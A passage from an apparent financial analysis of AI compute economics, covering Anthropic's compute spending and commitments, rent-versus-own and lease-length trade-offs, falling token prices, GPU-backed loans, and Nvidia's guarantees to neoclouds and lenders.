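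Anthropic earned about $6.80 in the first half for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers, close to the $6.50 in the Louisiana estimate. That return wouldn't last without research, because a lab that rented GPUs only to serve customers would soon be selling an outdated model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that the median version of a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks.

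SpaceX's prices look much worse when research is included. If every megawatt that serves customers needs another 2.7 megawatts for research, and each megawatt costs the $24 million a year that Anthropic agreed to pay in June, the lab spends $89 million to earn $64 million. At the long-term rate of about $10 million, it spends $36 million to earn the same amount. So Anthropic can afford SpaceX for part of its computing, as long as it gets most of the rest for far less.

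### Revenue per dollar of compute

Because serving and research depend on each other, revenue divided by all computing expense is a better test of the whole company. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives this ratio for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The other two ratios come from Anthropic's reported revenue and expenses.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
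|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | – | – | $0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | About $3.3bn | About $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 |

In the third quarter, revenue was $16.956 billion and computing expense was $9.863 billion. Anthropic attributes the weaker ratio to its $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

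The company doesn't say how much more that capacity cost than multi-year supply, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. If Anthropic had kept earning $2.08 per dollar of computing, its third-quarter revenue would have required $8.2 billion of computing, $1.7 billion less than it spent. If the higher price of short-term capacity explains the whole difference, that capacity cost about 50% more than it would have under multi-year contracts. The true premium may be larger, since Anthropic says its underlying efficiency improved during the quarter, or smaller, if some of the new capacity went to research or sat idle at first.

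Even so, the extra capacity appears to have paid for itself. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from one quarter to the next and computing expense by $4.3 billion, or $1.26 of new revenue for each additional dollar spent on computing. Some of that growth would have happened without the extra capacity, and some of the new computing was for models that were not yet generating revenue.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but the loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The drop in its adjusted operating margin, from 19% to 15% according to Cape Fear Advisors, is a better measure of how much the short-term leases hurt its profitability.

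### Rent or own

A lab that owns its cluster doesn't pay a data center owner's profit, but it has to raise the money, wait for construction and keep the old chips. In the cost estimate based on IREN's cluster, one IT megawatt costs $11.1 million a year at a 10% cost of capital, $10.2 million at 7% and $12.7 million at 15%.

Most labs pay more for capital than Microsoft does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that lenders would ordinarily ask for a higher return from a young company because they have less evidence of how it would cope with changes in technology or competition. A lab can borrow more cheaply if a supplier guarantees part of the debt. A data center owner with cheaper capital can charge the lab less than the lab's own cost and still make a profit, though the owner's lenders will also look at the lab's credit.

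Renting can be a good deal for the lab, as in Microsoft's contract with IREN. Microsoft pays about $10.3 million a year per megawatt, counting the value of its prepayment, which is almost exactly what owning the same cluster would cost it at 7%. But Microsoft doesn't have to build anything, and IREN keeps the risk that the GPUs will be worth little after five years.

SpaceX's prices are much higher than the cost of owning, so a lab needs another reason to pay them. The best one is to avoid the wait of 18 to 30 months for a new site. Ignoring discounting, the highest fee a lab should pay over five years to avoid the wait is:

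Highest fee = yearly cost of owning + (yearly revenue − yearly cost of owning) × delay in years ÷ 5

Revenue here means what the computing earns from customers after subtracting other serving costs. The next table uses $11.1 million as the cost of owning. The top row is close to the Louisiana estimate.

| Revenue per megawatt-year | Highest fee to avoid an 18-month wait | Highest fee to avoid a 30-month wait |
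|---|---|---|
| $60m | $25.8m | $35.5m |
| $30m | $16.8m | $20.5m |
| $15m | $12.3m | $13.0m |

A lab that earns $60 million a megawatt should take a five-year lease at Anthropic's June price of $24 million rather than wait 18 months, but a lab that earns only $30 million should wait. So speed is valuable mainly to labs that already have more customers than they can serve. A lab that needs the capacity for research can't fill in the first column, so it has to decide how much an earlier model would be worth.

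The lab can also rent while it builds. Renting for 18 months at Google's price of $38 million per megawatt per year, then running its own cluster for three and a half years, costs $96 million per megawatt. A five-year lease at $24 million per year costs $120 million. Renting first is therefore cheaper, provided the lab can leave the lease when its own site is ready. If the site opens a year late, the total rises to $123 million, which is more than the five-year lease.

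A lab that owns its GPUs also still has them after five years. They may be more useful to the lab than to an outside investor, because the lab can run smaller models on them without having to find a customer. In the earlier estimates, GB300s of that age are worth between 1% and 23% of their original price, which lowers the yearly cost of owning by at most $1.1 million per megawatt.

Anthropic couldn't afford to buy all the computing capacity it needs. According to Parekh, it has arranged about 15 gigawatts for the coming years, which would cost more than $750 billion to build. Tully reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in its October prospectus. If it spent all of that and the $81.3 billion from its stock market listing, it could build about 4.6 gigawatts at IREN's costs.

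### Leased chips in dedicated sites

In a program it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips for sites that partners secure and run. This arrangement falls between renting a full cluster and owning one. Forlini reports that the rent will total $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic's first such site opened in 2026.

The aim is to "secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to the prospectus that Global Data Center Hub quotes. IREN's internal rent for a building with power and cooling is $1.56 million per megawatt-year, about 14% of the cost of a complete cluster. So a lab can reserve space for far more computing than it is sure to need, then order chips when it knows more about demand. If demand is lower than expected, the lab still hasn't spent most of the money.

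The lab can also wait to see which chips are best. Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, and it spent years building the software that assigns work among them. A lab that could use only one kind of chip would gain less from waiting.

Some of the contracts cover 20 years of space, which at IREN's internal rent would cost $31.2 million per megawatt, slightly more than IREN paid for the servers. Anthropic's long contracts also have yearly price increases, and some require it to pay uncapped fuel costs. Anthropic has therefore taken on part of the risk that IREN bears with Microsoft, that a building may outlast the need for it.

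Accounts differ on how many of its chips Anthropic will own. Tully writes that it will buy chips in some cases, and Parekh writes that it is starting to buy TPUs outright. Its low spending on property and equipment suggests that it has relied far more on leasing so far. Either way, it avoids paying a cloud company's profit on the chips. Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from the program, but it hasn't published a cost per megawatt to compare with SpaceX's fee.

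### Fix the price or renew every year

A lab that rents must still choose how long to commit. Suppose that, per megawatt, it can pay $9.7 million a year for five years or sign a new one-year contract each year, starting at $20 million. At a 7.1% discount rate, the five fixed payments have a present value of $39.7 million.

The one-year contracts would cost the same as the fixed-fee lease only if market rents fell by about 41% every year. The lab would then pay $20.0 million in the first year, followed by $11.8 million, $7.0 million, $4.1 million and $2.4 million. Prices for one-year H100 contracts fell by about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, so a lab that will use the capacity for all five years should almost certainly take the fixed fee.

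The next table gives each option's discounted cost as an equal yearly amount. The last column is for a lab that can leave the five-year contract at the end of any year and rent at the market price.

| Yearly fall in market rents | Renew every year | Five-year fee, no exit | Five-year fee with exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.0m | $9.7m | $9.7m |
| 21% | $13.6m | $9.7m | $9.4m |
| 29% | $11.8m | $9.7m | $8.4m |
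| 41% | $9.7m | $9.7m | $6.9m |
| 50% | $8.4m | $9.7m | $6.0m |

The fixed fee often costs less even if the lab stops needing the GPUs early. With rents falling 21% a year, three one-year contracts cost $42.6 million, more than all five years at the fixed fee, while two cost $32.4 million. The lab should commit if it expects to use the GPUs for at least three years, even if they would sit idle for the last two. Subletting the idle GPUs would lower its net cost.

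Few labs get this choice, though. Microsoft agreed to the fixed price in 2025, before the shortage, while IREN's three-year customers paid close to $20 million in 2026. In July 2026, prices for GB300s were about $13.3 million a year on a six-year contract and $22.5 million on a one-year contract. At those prices, the choice is much closer, and successive one-year contracts are cheaper if rents fall by more than 24% a year.

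### What an exit right is worth

In the example with the $9.7 million fee, the right to leave saves the lab only $0.3 million a year if rents fall 21% a year, because the market price stays above the fee until the fifth year. If rents fall 41% a year, it saves $2.8 million a year. Like insurance, the right saves the lab the most when it would otherwise regret signing. The owner bears that loss instead, so it will usually charge more for a lease that includes the right.

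The right to leave is worth much less to SpaceX's customers, because SpaceX can leave too. They can escape a fall in rents, but they can't count on keeping a low fee if rents rise. A mutual exit right still protects a lab if its own demand falls, because it can stop paying after 90 days. The right is less useful while demand is strong, because the lab then needs somewhere else to run its models before it can leave.

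### $900 billion of promises

Anthropic's total obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier reports gave totals between $542 billion and $750 billion, partly because they counted different groups of contracts. About $214 billion of the November total is cancelable or conditional.

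The next table breaks down the total by when Anthropic expects to incur it. The last column shows the revenue Anthropic would need each year for these obligations to equal 58% of revenue, as computing did in the third quarter.

| Period | Total | Average per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn | $122bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn | $202bn |
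| 2031 to 2045 | About $449bn | $30bn | $52bn |

Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, so it would have to triple by the late 2020s to keep the ratio where it is. Parekh reports that Anthropic projects roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which is almost enough. But the table includes only contracts Anthropic has already signed. The company will probably sign more before 2030, which would raise the revenue it needs.

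Anthropic's finances could be comfortable or very tight over the next year, depending on how fast it grows. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that it will take in $193.6 billion from October 2026 to September 2027 if it keeps growing as fast as it did in the third quarter, and $81.7 billion if growth slows sharply. The obligations due in that year would use 37% of that money in the first case and 87% in the second.

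Falling revenue would be worse. If computing costs stayed at their third-quarter level, a 42% drop in revenue would leave nothing for salaries or other expenses.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" over AI bills among American companies in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern about costs fair. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% in the next quarter, but the $5.4 billion it added was less than the $6.8 billion it had added the quarter before. Cape Fear Advisors found no earlier quarter in the company's published record in which dollar growth had slowed.

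### Falling prices for model output

A lab sells its output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Zhang and colleagues tracked prices, usage and test scores for model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. They found that the price for a given quality of output fell 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, halving in less than seven months.

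Companies released new models that did more for the same money, and rarely cut the price of existing ones. Customers moved to the new models. The average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because many of them used the savings to buy better models.

A lab that pays a fixed fee therefore has to produce more with each GPU-hour every year. If prices fall 71%, it needs about 3.4 times as much quality-adjusted output from the same GPU to keep its revenue per hour steady. It can achieve this by running its models more efficiently or by selling better ones.

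If the lab only doubles its output each year, revenue per GPU-hour falls 42% a year from the $19 in the Louisiana estimate. With $1 of other serving costs, revenue would no longer cover Google's fee after about nine months. It would fall below Microsoft's fee, the lowest in any of the main contracts, after almost three years, with two years left on the lease.

22V Research (2026) expects output per watt to rise with each new generation of chips, which should offset part of the fall in token prices. A lab partway through a five-year lease doesn't get that improvement on the chips it already rents. It has to rely on software and better models, while a competitor with newer chips can charge less.

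So far, Anthropic has stayed well ahead. Its revenue per dollar of compute tripled between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, even though prices fell throughout. The OpenRouter figures probably also overstate the danger to Anthropic, because they cover customers who can switch by changing a line of code and leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which tend to switch more slowly.

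In the same data, the median frontier version lost 96% of its share of OpenRouter revenue within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. The versions still on sale after a year earned nearly as many dollars as before, but only because spending on the whole marketplace had grown about twelvefold. If that growth stopped while rivals kept improving, a model's revenue would collapse within months. Developers typically withdraw a version after 16 months, so a lab has to pay for a five-year lease with revenue from a series of models, most of which don't exist when it signs.

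### How much should a lab commit to?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed these concerns at a conference in December 2025. He said the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue the computing will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen, so it can still pay if demand is weak.

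Nobody outside the company can check this, because it doesn't publish its range of forecasts. Its commitments have also grown since he spoke. Fixed or minimum purchase commitments alone rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. His description will hold for the late 2020s only if Anthropic would bring in well over $117 billion a year even in a poor outcome, or if it can cancel or postpone much of what it has signed.

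A cautious plan also has a price. For any one year, signing up for another megawatt in advance is cheaper than renting it later if:

Chance of needing the megawatt > long-term price ÷ short-term price

At July 2026 prices, that is $13.3 million ÷ $22.5 million, or 59%. A lab minimizing only its average cost would sign for every megawatt it was at least 59% likely to need. If Anthropic signs only for what it would need in its 10th-percentile scenario, each megawatt is about 90% likely to be useful. On price alone, that makes sense only if short-term capacity costs at most 11% more than capacity under a fixed-fee lease. A buyer this cautious should expect to pay for expensive capacity when demand is strong, such as the $5.0 billion Anthropic took in the third quarter.

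The formula leaves out bankruptcy, which is the best reason for caution. Having far too many GPUs can bankrupt a lab, whereas having too few only reduces its profit. Anthropic does have large cash reserves. Its stock market listing alone raised enough to cover about a year of computing costs, according to *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026). Those proceeds and the cash reported in its October prospectus would together cover the first year's obligations almost three times, but less than two years of the larger bills that follow.

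Anthropic is also trying to get its customers to make long, fixed commitments like its own. Kahn reports that it offers businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that require a minimum spend. By June, customers had committed to purchases worth only about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. While the price of model output is falling this quickly, a business has good reason to avoid a long commitment, even at a discount.

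## Who bears the loss if prices fall or a customer leaves

When market rents fall, an AI lab with a binding five-year contract bears most of the loss, because it has to keep paying the old price. A lab with a 90-day exit can leave, and then the loss falls on the data center owner and possibly its lenders. If the lab goes bankrupt, the owner is in nearly the same position under either contract.

Nvidia has agreed to cover some of these losses. Its guarantees should work well if one customer fails, but they are harder to rely on if demand for GPUs collapses everywhere, because Nvidia's own income would fall at the same time.

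### One cluster and two shocks

Suppose an owner buys $29.0 million of GB300 servers for each IT megawatt, as IREN did, and puts them in a rented building. A lab pays $13.3 million a year per megawatt, the July 2026 price for a six-year contract. After $1.46 million in running costs and $1.56 million in rent, the owner keeps $10.28 million a year.

The owner borrowed 75% of the servers' price, or $21.75 million, at 9%. It repays the loan in five equal yearly payments of $5.59 million. Its shareholders put in the other $7.25 million.

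The table shows the losses if, after one year, market rents halve, the lab defaults, or both happen. Losses cover the remaining four years and are not discounted. The table assumes that a lab with an exit right uses it immediately, and that the GPUs sit idle for six months after a default because the owner had no warning.

| Event | Five-year binding contract | 90-day exit |
|---|---|---|
| Market rents halve | Lab overpays by $26.6m | Lab overpays by $1.6m, owner loses $25.0m |
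| Lab defaults, rents hold | Owner loses $6.65m | Owner loses $6.65m |
| Lab defaults and rents halve | Owner loses $29.9m | Owner loses $29.9m |

If rents halve, the loss is $26.6 million under either contract, so the exit right changes only who bears it. The fee Google pays SpaceX is nearly three times the fee in the example and probably includes some charge for that risk.

A default does limited damage while GPUs are scarce, because the owner can soon find another customer. But labs are most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and rents would probably fall then too. The contract gives the owner a legal claim to the unpaid fees, but the owner would have to share whatever the bankrupt lab has left with many other creditors.

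The owner's lenders bear the next loss. At half the old rent, the owner has $3.63 million a year left after running costs and the building, but its loan payments are $5.59 million a year. It still owes $18.1 million on the loan, and four years of the lower income have a present value of only $11.8 million at 9%. The lenders therefore lose about $6.4 million, unless the GPUs earn something after the fifth year or the owner can pay from another business.

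### How lenders protect themselves

A GPU loan usually goes to a separate company that owns the chips and holds the customer contracts. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) covers a $3.1 billion loan to one such company, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V. The lenders release the money in stages, as GPUs arrive at sites that have working power and enough electricity contracted for the full length of the customer's agreement. They also have a first claim on nearly everything the borrower owns.

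CoreWeave can take money out only if the loan payments are up to date and a cash reserve is full. If a breach of a customer contract is serious enough to allow termination, a "cash trap" holds the money back for the lenders.

The separate company keeps CoreWeave's other creditors from claiming these GPUs, but CoreWeave guarantees the loan, so a large loss at one cluster could spread to the rest of the business. According to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company had $24.9 billion of debt and $4.8 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of March. A 13% write-down of its property and equipment would have wiped out that equity on paper, and interest was already taking 26% of its revenue.

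Lenders base the size of a loan mainly on the project's income. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders want a project's cash to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments, which typically allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the equipment's value. In the example, the ratio starts at 1.84 and drops to 0.65 when rents halve. Lenders prefer customers who can't leave because a lender that wanted a ratio of 1.3 even at half the rent would lend only $10.9 million, and the owner would have to find another $10.9 million.

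A data center owner with a financially strong customer may need little of its own money to buy GPUs. IREN's $3.65 billion debt package and a $1.94 billion prepayment from its customer, Microsoft, together equal about 96% of the GPU cost. Most of the money IREN itself has at risk is in the buildings.

A customer that pays in advance takes on the same kind of risk as a lender, but often has no claim on the equipment. If the owner fails before it delivers, the customer may lose both its money and the computing it paid for. Nishball and colleagues found neoclouds asking one-year customers for up to 100% of the contract's value upfront.

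### Do GPUs lose value faster than owners repay the loans?

CoreWeave's lenders agreed to value its GPUs on a straight-line schedule that falls by a sixth of the purchase price each year and reaches zero after six years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave also uses six years in its accounts. The lenders' schedule is cautious about the GPUs' value after that, since it excludes anything they might still earn or sell for.

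Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that GPUs lose value faster than owners repay the loans against them. The next table tests this on the $21.75 million loan in the example.

| End of year | Loan still owed | GPU value, six-year straight line | GPU value, falling 29% a year | GPU value, falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.1m | $24.2m | $20.6m | $17.4m |
| 2 | $14.2m | $19.3m | $14.6m | $10.4m |
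| 3 | $9.8m | $14.5m | $10.4m | $6.3m |
| 4 | $5.1m | $9.7m | $7.4m | $3.8m |

The GPUs remain worth more than the loan throughout its term if their value falls by less than about 30% a year. Feeley cites a broad index of H100 rents that fell 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, or about a third a year, which is slightly above that limit. One-year contract prices fell by 21% a year over a similar period, a rate that would have left the lenders with a comfortable margin.

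A shortfall in the GPUs' value doesn't by itself cause a loss. If the customer keeps paying, the fees repay the loan even if nobody would buy the GPUs. Lenders usually ban owners from selling GPU servers, which keeps the machines earning those fees but also stops an owner who expects prices to fall from selling while the GPUs are still valuable.

### What the customer's credit does to the interest rate

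The lowest interest rate found on a CoreWeave loan was for an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the loan, calls it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. The lenders relied heavily on Meta, whose contracts backing the loan are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

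Other CoreWeave loans charge a margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars. CoreWeave announced a margin of 4.50 percentage points on the $3.1 billion loan. The table assumes a SOFR of 3.65%, as the figures from Nishball and colleagues imply.

| Borrower and loan | Source of repayment | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5bn | Meta's contracts | 5.9% on the fixed-rate part |
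| IREN, $3.65bn | Microsoft's contract | About 7.1% |
| CoreWeave, $3.1bn | Unnamed customers | About 8.2% |
| IREN, other projects | Customers without investment-grade credit | 9.0% |
| CoreWeave, $2.6bn | Several customers on shorter contracts | About 9.2% |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | The company as a whole | About 10% |

CoreWeave pays only 0.9 percentage points more on the Meta-backed loan than Meta pays on its own five-year bonds. Nishball and colleagues attribute that difference to the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver. Without a customer like Meta, a neocloud's borrowing costs can consume most of its profit. In their model, raising the interest rate from 5.62% to 10% cuts the neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

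The $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 also exposes lenders to the price of old GPUs. CoreWeave (2026) says the loan lasts about five years, while the customer contracts average about three. When those contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the GPUs to someone else. CoreWeave presents the loan as evidence that lenders have confidence in GPUs, but the lenders charged one percentage point more than they had in May, and both rating agencies rated the loan below investment grade.

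On a loan repaid in equal payments, like the one in the example, the owner still owes 45% of the original amount after three years. The lenders depend on rent from a second round of customers to get that money back. If those customers pay half the old rent, the owner can cover only about two-thirds of each loan payment.

### Taking over Colossus

In June 2025, before SpaceX owned it, xAI arranged a $5 billion debt facility secured by its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster. If xAI defaulted, the lenders could take over the cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. McNulty puts the interest rate on the debt at up to 12.5%, higher than the rate on any loan in the table. xAI was using the cluster itself, so there were no fees from an outside customer to help repay the debt.

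McNulty doubts that the lenders would want to run a data center. A large cluster depends on staff who know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. If the staff left, the lenders could be left with GPUs and nobody able to keep them working together.

A lender would have real difficulty running the cluster itself, although it could hire another neocloud to do so. It would also have to find a customer. Anthropic's lease of all of Colossus 1 in 2026 suggests that a lender could have found one then, but SpaceX was running the cluster and compute was scarce. A lender that seized it after a crash in AI demand would have neither advantage.

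Under the plan for Colossus 2, a separate company would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and $12.5 billion from lenders. It would use the money to buy GPUs and lease them to xAI for five years. The lenders would have a claim on the chips but not on xAI's wider business. The shareholders would provide 37.5% of the money and lose all of it before the lenders lost anything, so Nvidia would be among the first to lose money on chips it had sold.

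### Nvidia as insurer

Nvidia reduces the risk for some lenders by promising a minimum income or a minimum value. Under a capacity backstop, it agrees to rent a neocloud's GPUs at set prices if the neocloud can't find better-paying customers. In return, it takes a share of whatever customers pay above those prices.

Nishball and colleagues give an example in which a GB300 rents for $6.75 an hour and Nvidia's guaranteed price in the first year is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference:

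Nvidia's share = 40% × ($6.75 − $3.68) = $1.23 an hour

When a GPU rents for $6.76 an hour, the neocloud keeps $5.52 and Nvidia gets $1.23. If the market price halves to $3.38, the neocloud uses Nvidia's backstop and gets $3.68, which is $1.84 less than before. Nvidia loses its $1.23 share and also pays about 30 cents an hour more than the GPU is worth, so it bears $1.53 of the $3.38 drop.

At the guaranteed prices, the owner would roughly break even or lose a little over six years. But those prices would cover the loan payments, so the guarantee protects lenders much better than it protects shareholders. One of the first public examples is SharonAI's project in Australia, where Nvidia guarantees up to $4.88 billion for as many as 40,000 GB300s, or about $2.33 per GPU-hour.

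Nvidia also planned to guarantee that chips in a $500 billion leasing program would keep at least 25% of their original value during the lease, Pinsent Masons reports. If a GPU were worth 23% of its purchase price after five years, as July 2026 rents implied for a GB300, Nvidia would owe 2% of that price, rising to 24% if the GPU were worth only 1%.

This guarantee can leave lenders with a large uncovered loss if a customer defaults in the middle of a lease. In the example, if GPU values fall 40% a year and the customer defaults after two years, the lenders are owed $14.2 million on GPUs worth $10.4 million. The GPUs have kept 36% of their value, so Nvidia pays nothing, and the lenders are $3.7 million short. Some investors in the leasing program would agree to take such losses first in exchange for a higher return. The lab gets no direct protection, because Nvidia's guarantee is to the investors.

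In Ohio, Nvidia guarantees the data centers themselves. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease there with SB Energy, which will build and own the campus. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains the order of payment if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent:

1. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
2. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
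3. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion in total.

OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for any payments it makes under the guarantee, but the guarantee applies only if OpenAI is already failing to meet its obligations, which is when its promise to repay is worth least. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, has said that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

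### Does this concentrate the risk?

Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026) reports that critics call Nvidia's financing circular because the company helps fund customers who then spend much of the money on its hardware. Nvidia gets more than 90% of its revenue from data centers. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, data center owners would call on Nvidia's guarantees just as they stopped buying its chips.

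Nvidia could probably survive that, but its exposure could reach $266 billion, about four times the $64.9 billion profit that Technopolis News reports for its third quarter. That total includes $36 billion in reported commitments to AI clouds in July 2026 and the $105 billion limit in Ohio. The other $125 billion is what the 25% guarantee would cost if the leasing program bought $500 billion of chips and they all became worthless.

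That is the maximum, and it is very unlikely. Much of the leasing program may never happen, and even old GPUs and empty data centers would have some value. Nvidia has more than enough income to cover ordinary losses, such as the failure of a few neoclouds.

Nvidia's other reply is that its chips hold their value well. Besides the old A100s it cited against Burry, it points to regular software updates that keep older chips useful, as Pinsent Masons explains. Bankers and investors remain less convinced of the chips' value, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Nvidia knows more than they do about its future products, but those products also make its old chips obsolete.

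Nishball and colleagues compare Nvidia to a central bank that lends when nobody else will. They expect Nvidia's backstops to support a wider range of cloud companies until lenders learn to judge GPU projects for themselves. Without the backstops, they argue, almost all new capacity would depend on the credit of a few hyperscalers, which would also concentrate risk. But a central bank can create money in a crisis, while Nvidia would have to pay from its savings and whatever it was still earning. The backstops spread the risk of one customer's failure but add to the damage from an industry-wide slump.

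### Depending on one customer

Stanciuc notes that Anthropic has overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer, reportedly supplying 34.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic also supplied about two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business.

SpaceX can absorb a customer's departure more easily than most data center owners can. About half of its revenue comes from rockets and satellites, and it could use some of the GPUs itself. A neocloud has neither another large business nor its own use for the GPUs.

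CoreWeave has become less dependent on its largest customer, whose share of revenue fell from 72% in the first half of 2025 to 40% in the first half of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Total revenue more than doubled over that period, so CoreWeave earned more from that customer even as its share fell. Another customer now supplies 26% of revenue, so CoreWeave still relies heavily on two companies.

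Adding customers also helps less if different owners depend on the same labs. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, and CoreWeave's August loan was tied to capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Anthropic also has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda. If it defaulted, many owners would be looking for new customers at the same time, so assuming only six idle months would be optimistic.

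### When suppliers can't borrow

Borrowing became much harder in the autumn of 2026. AI companies and their suppliers issued $23 billion of debt worldwide in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to figures Parekh cites. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers. He predicted that many neoclouds would fail.

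Musk competes with those neoclouds, and he exaggerated. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius, for example, could still borrow, but only for 364 days. Participants in the market for riskier bonds were waiting for the American midterm elections, so some of the drop may have been temporary. Strong borrowers had much less trouble. Musk said SpaceX, for instance, had raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs.

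A short loan adds a risk that neither the customer's contract nor Nvidia's backstop removes. The owner has to refinance within a year, but the GPUs take several years to earn back what they cost. If nobody will refinance the loan, the owner could fail even with a reliable customer.

Conditions did not clearly improve after the elections. *Banks are getting nervous about lending to data center operators* (Mark, 2026) reports that lenders were paying closer attention to construction deadlines and to whether customers could leave. *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026) relays a Reuters report that lenders were tightening terms even where hyperscalers guaranteed repayment. Both are secondhand accounts from small outlets, but they are consistent with the fall in lending.

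Labs are also at risk if their suppliers can't get financing. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers' capacity may then be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs, AMD's agreement depends partly on financing terms, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its site.

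Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for capacity that never arrives, but it would still need the computing power. With fewer new clusters opening, SpaceX and other owners could charge more for theirs. A lending squeeze can therefore help an owner whose GPUs are already running, as long as the owner doesn't need a new loan.
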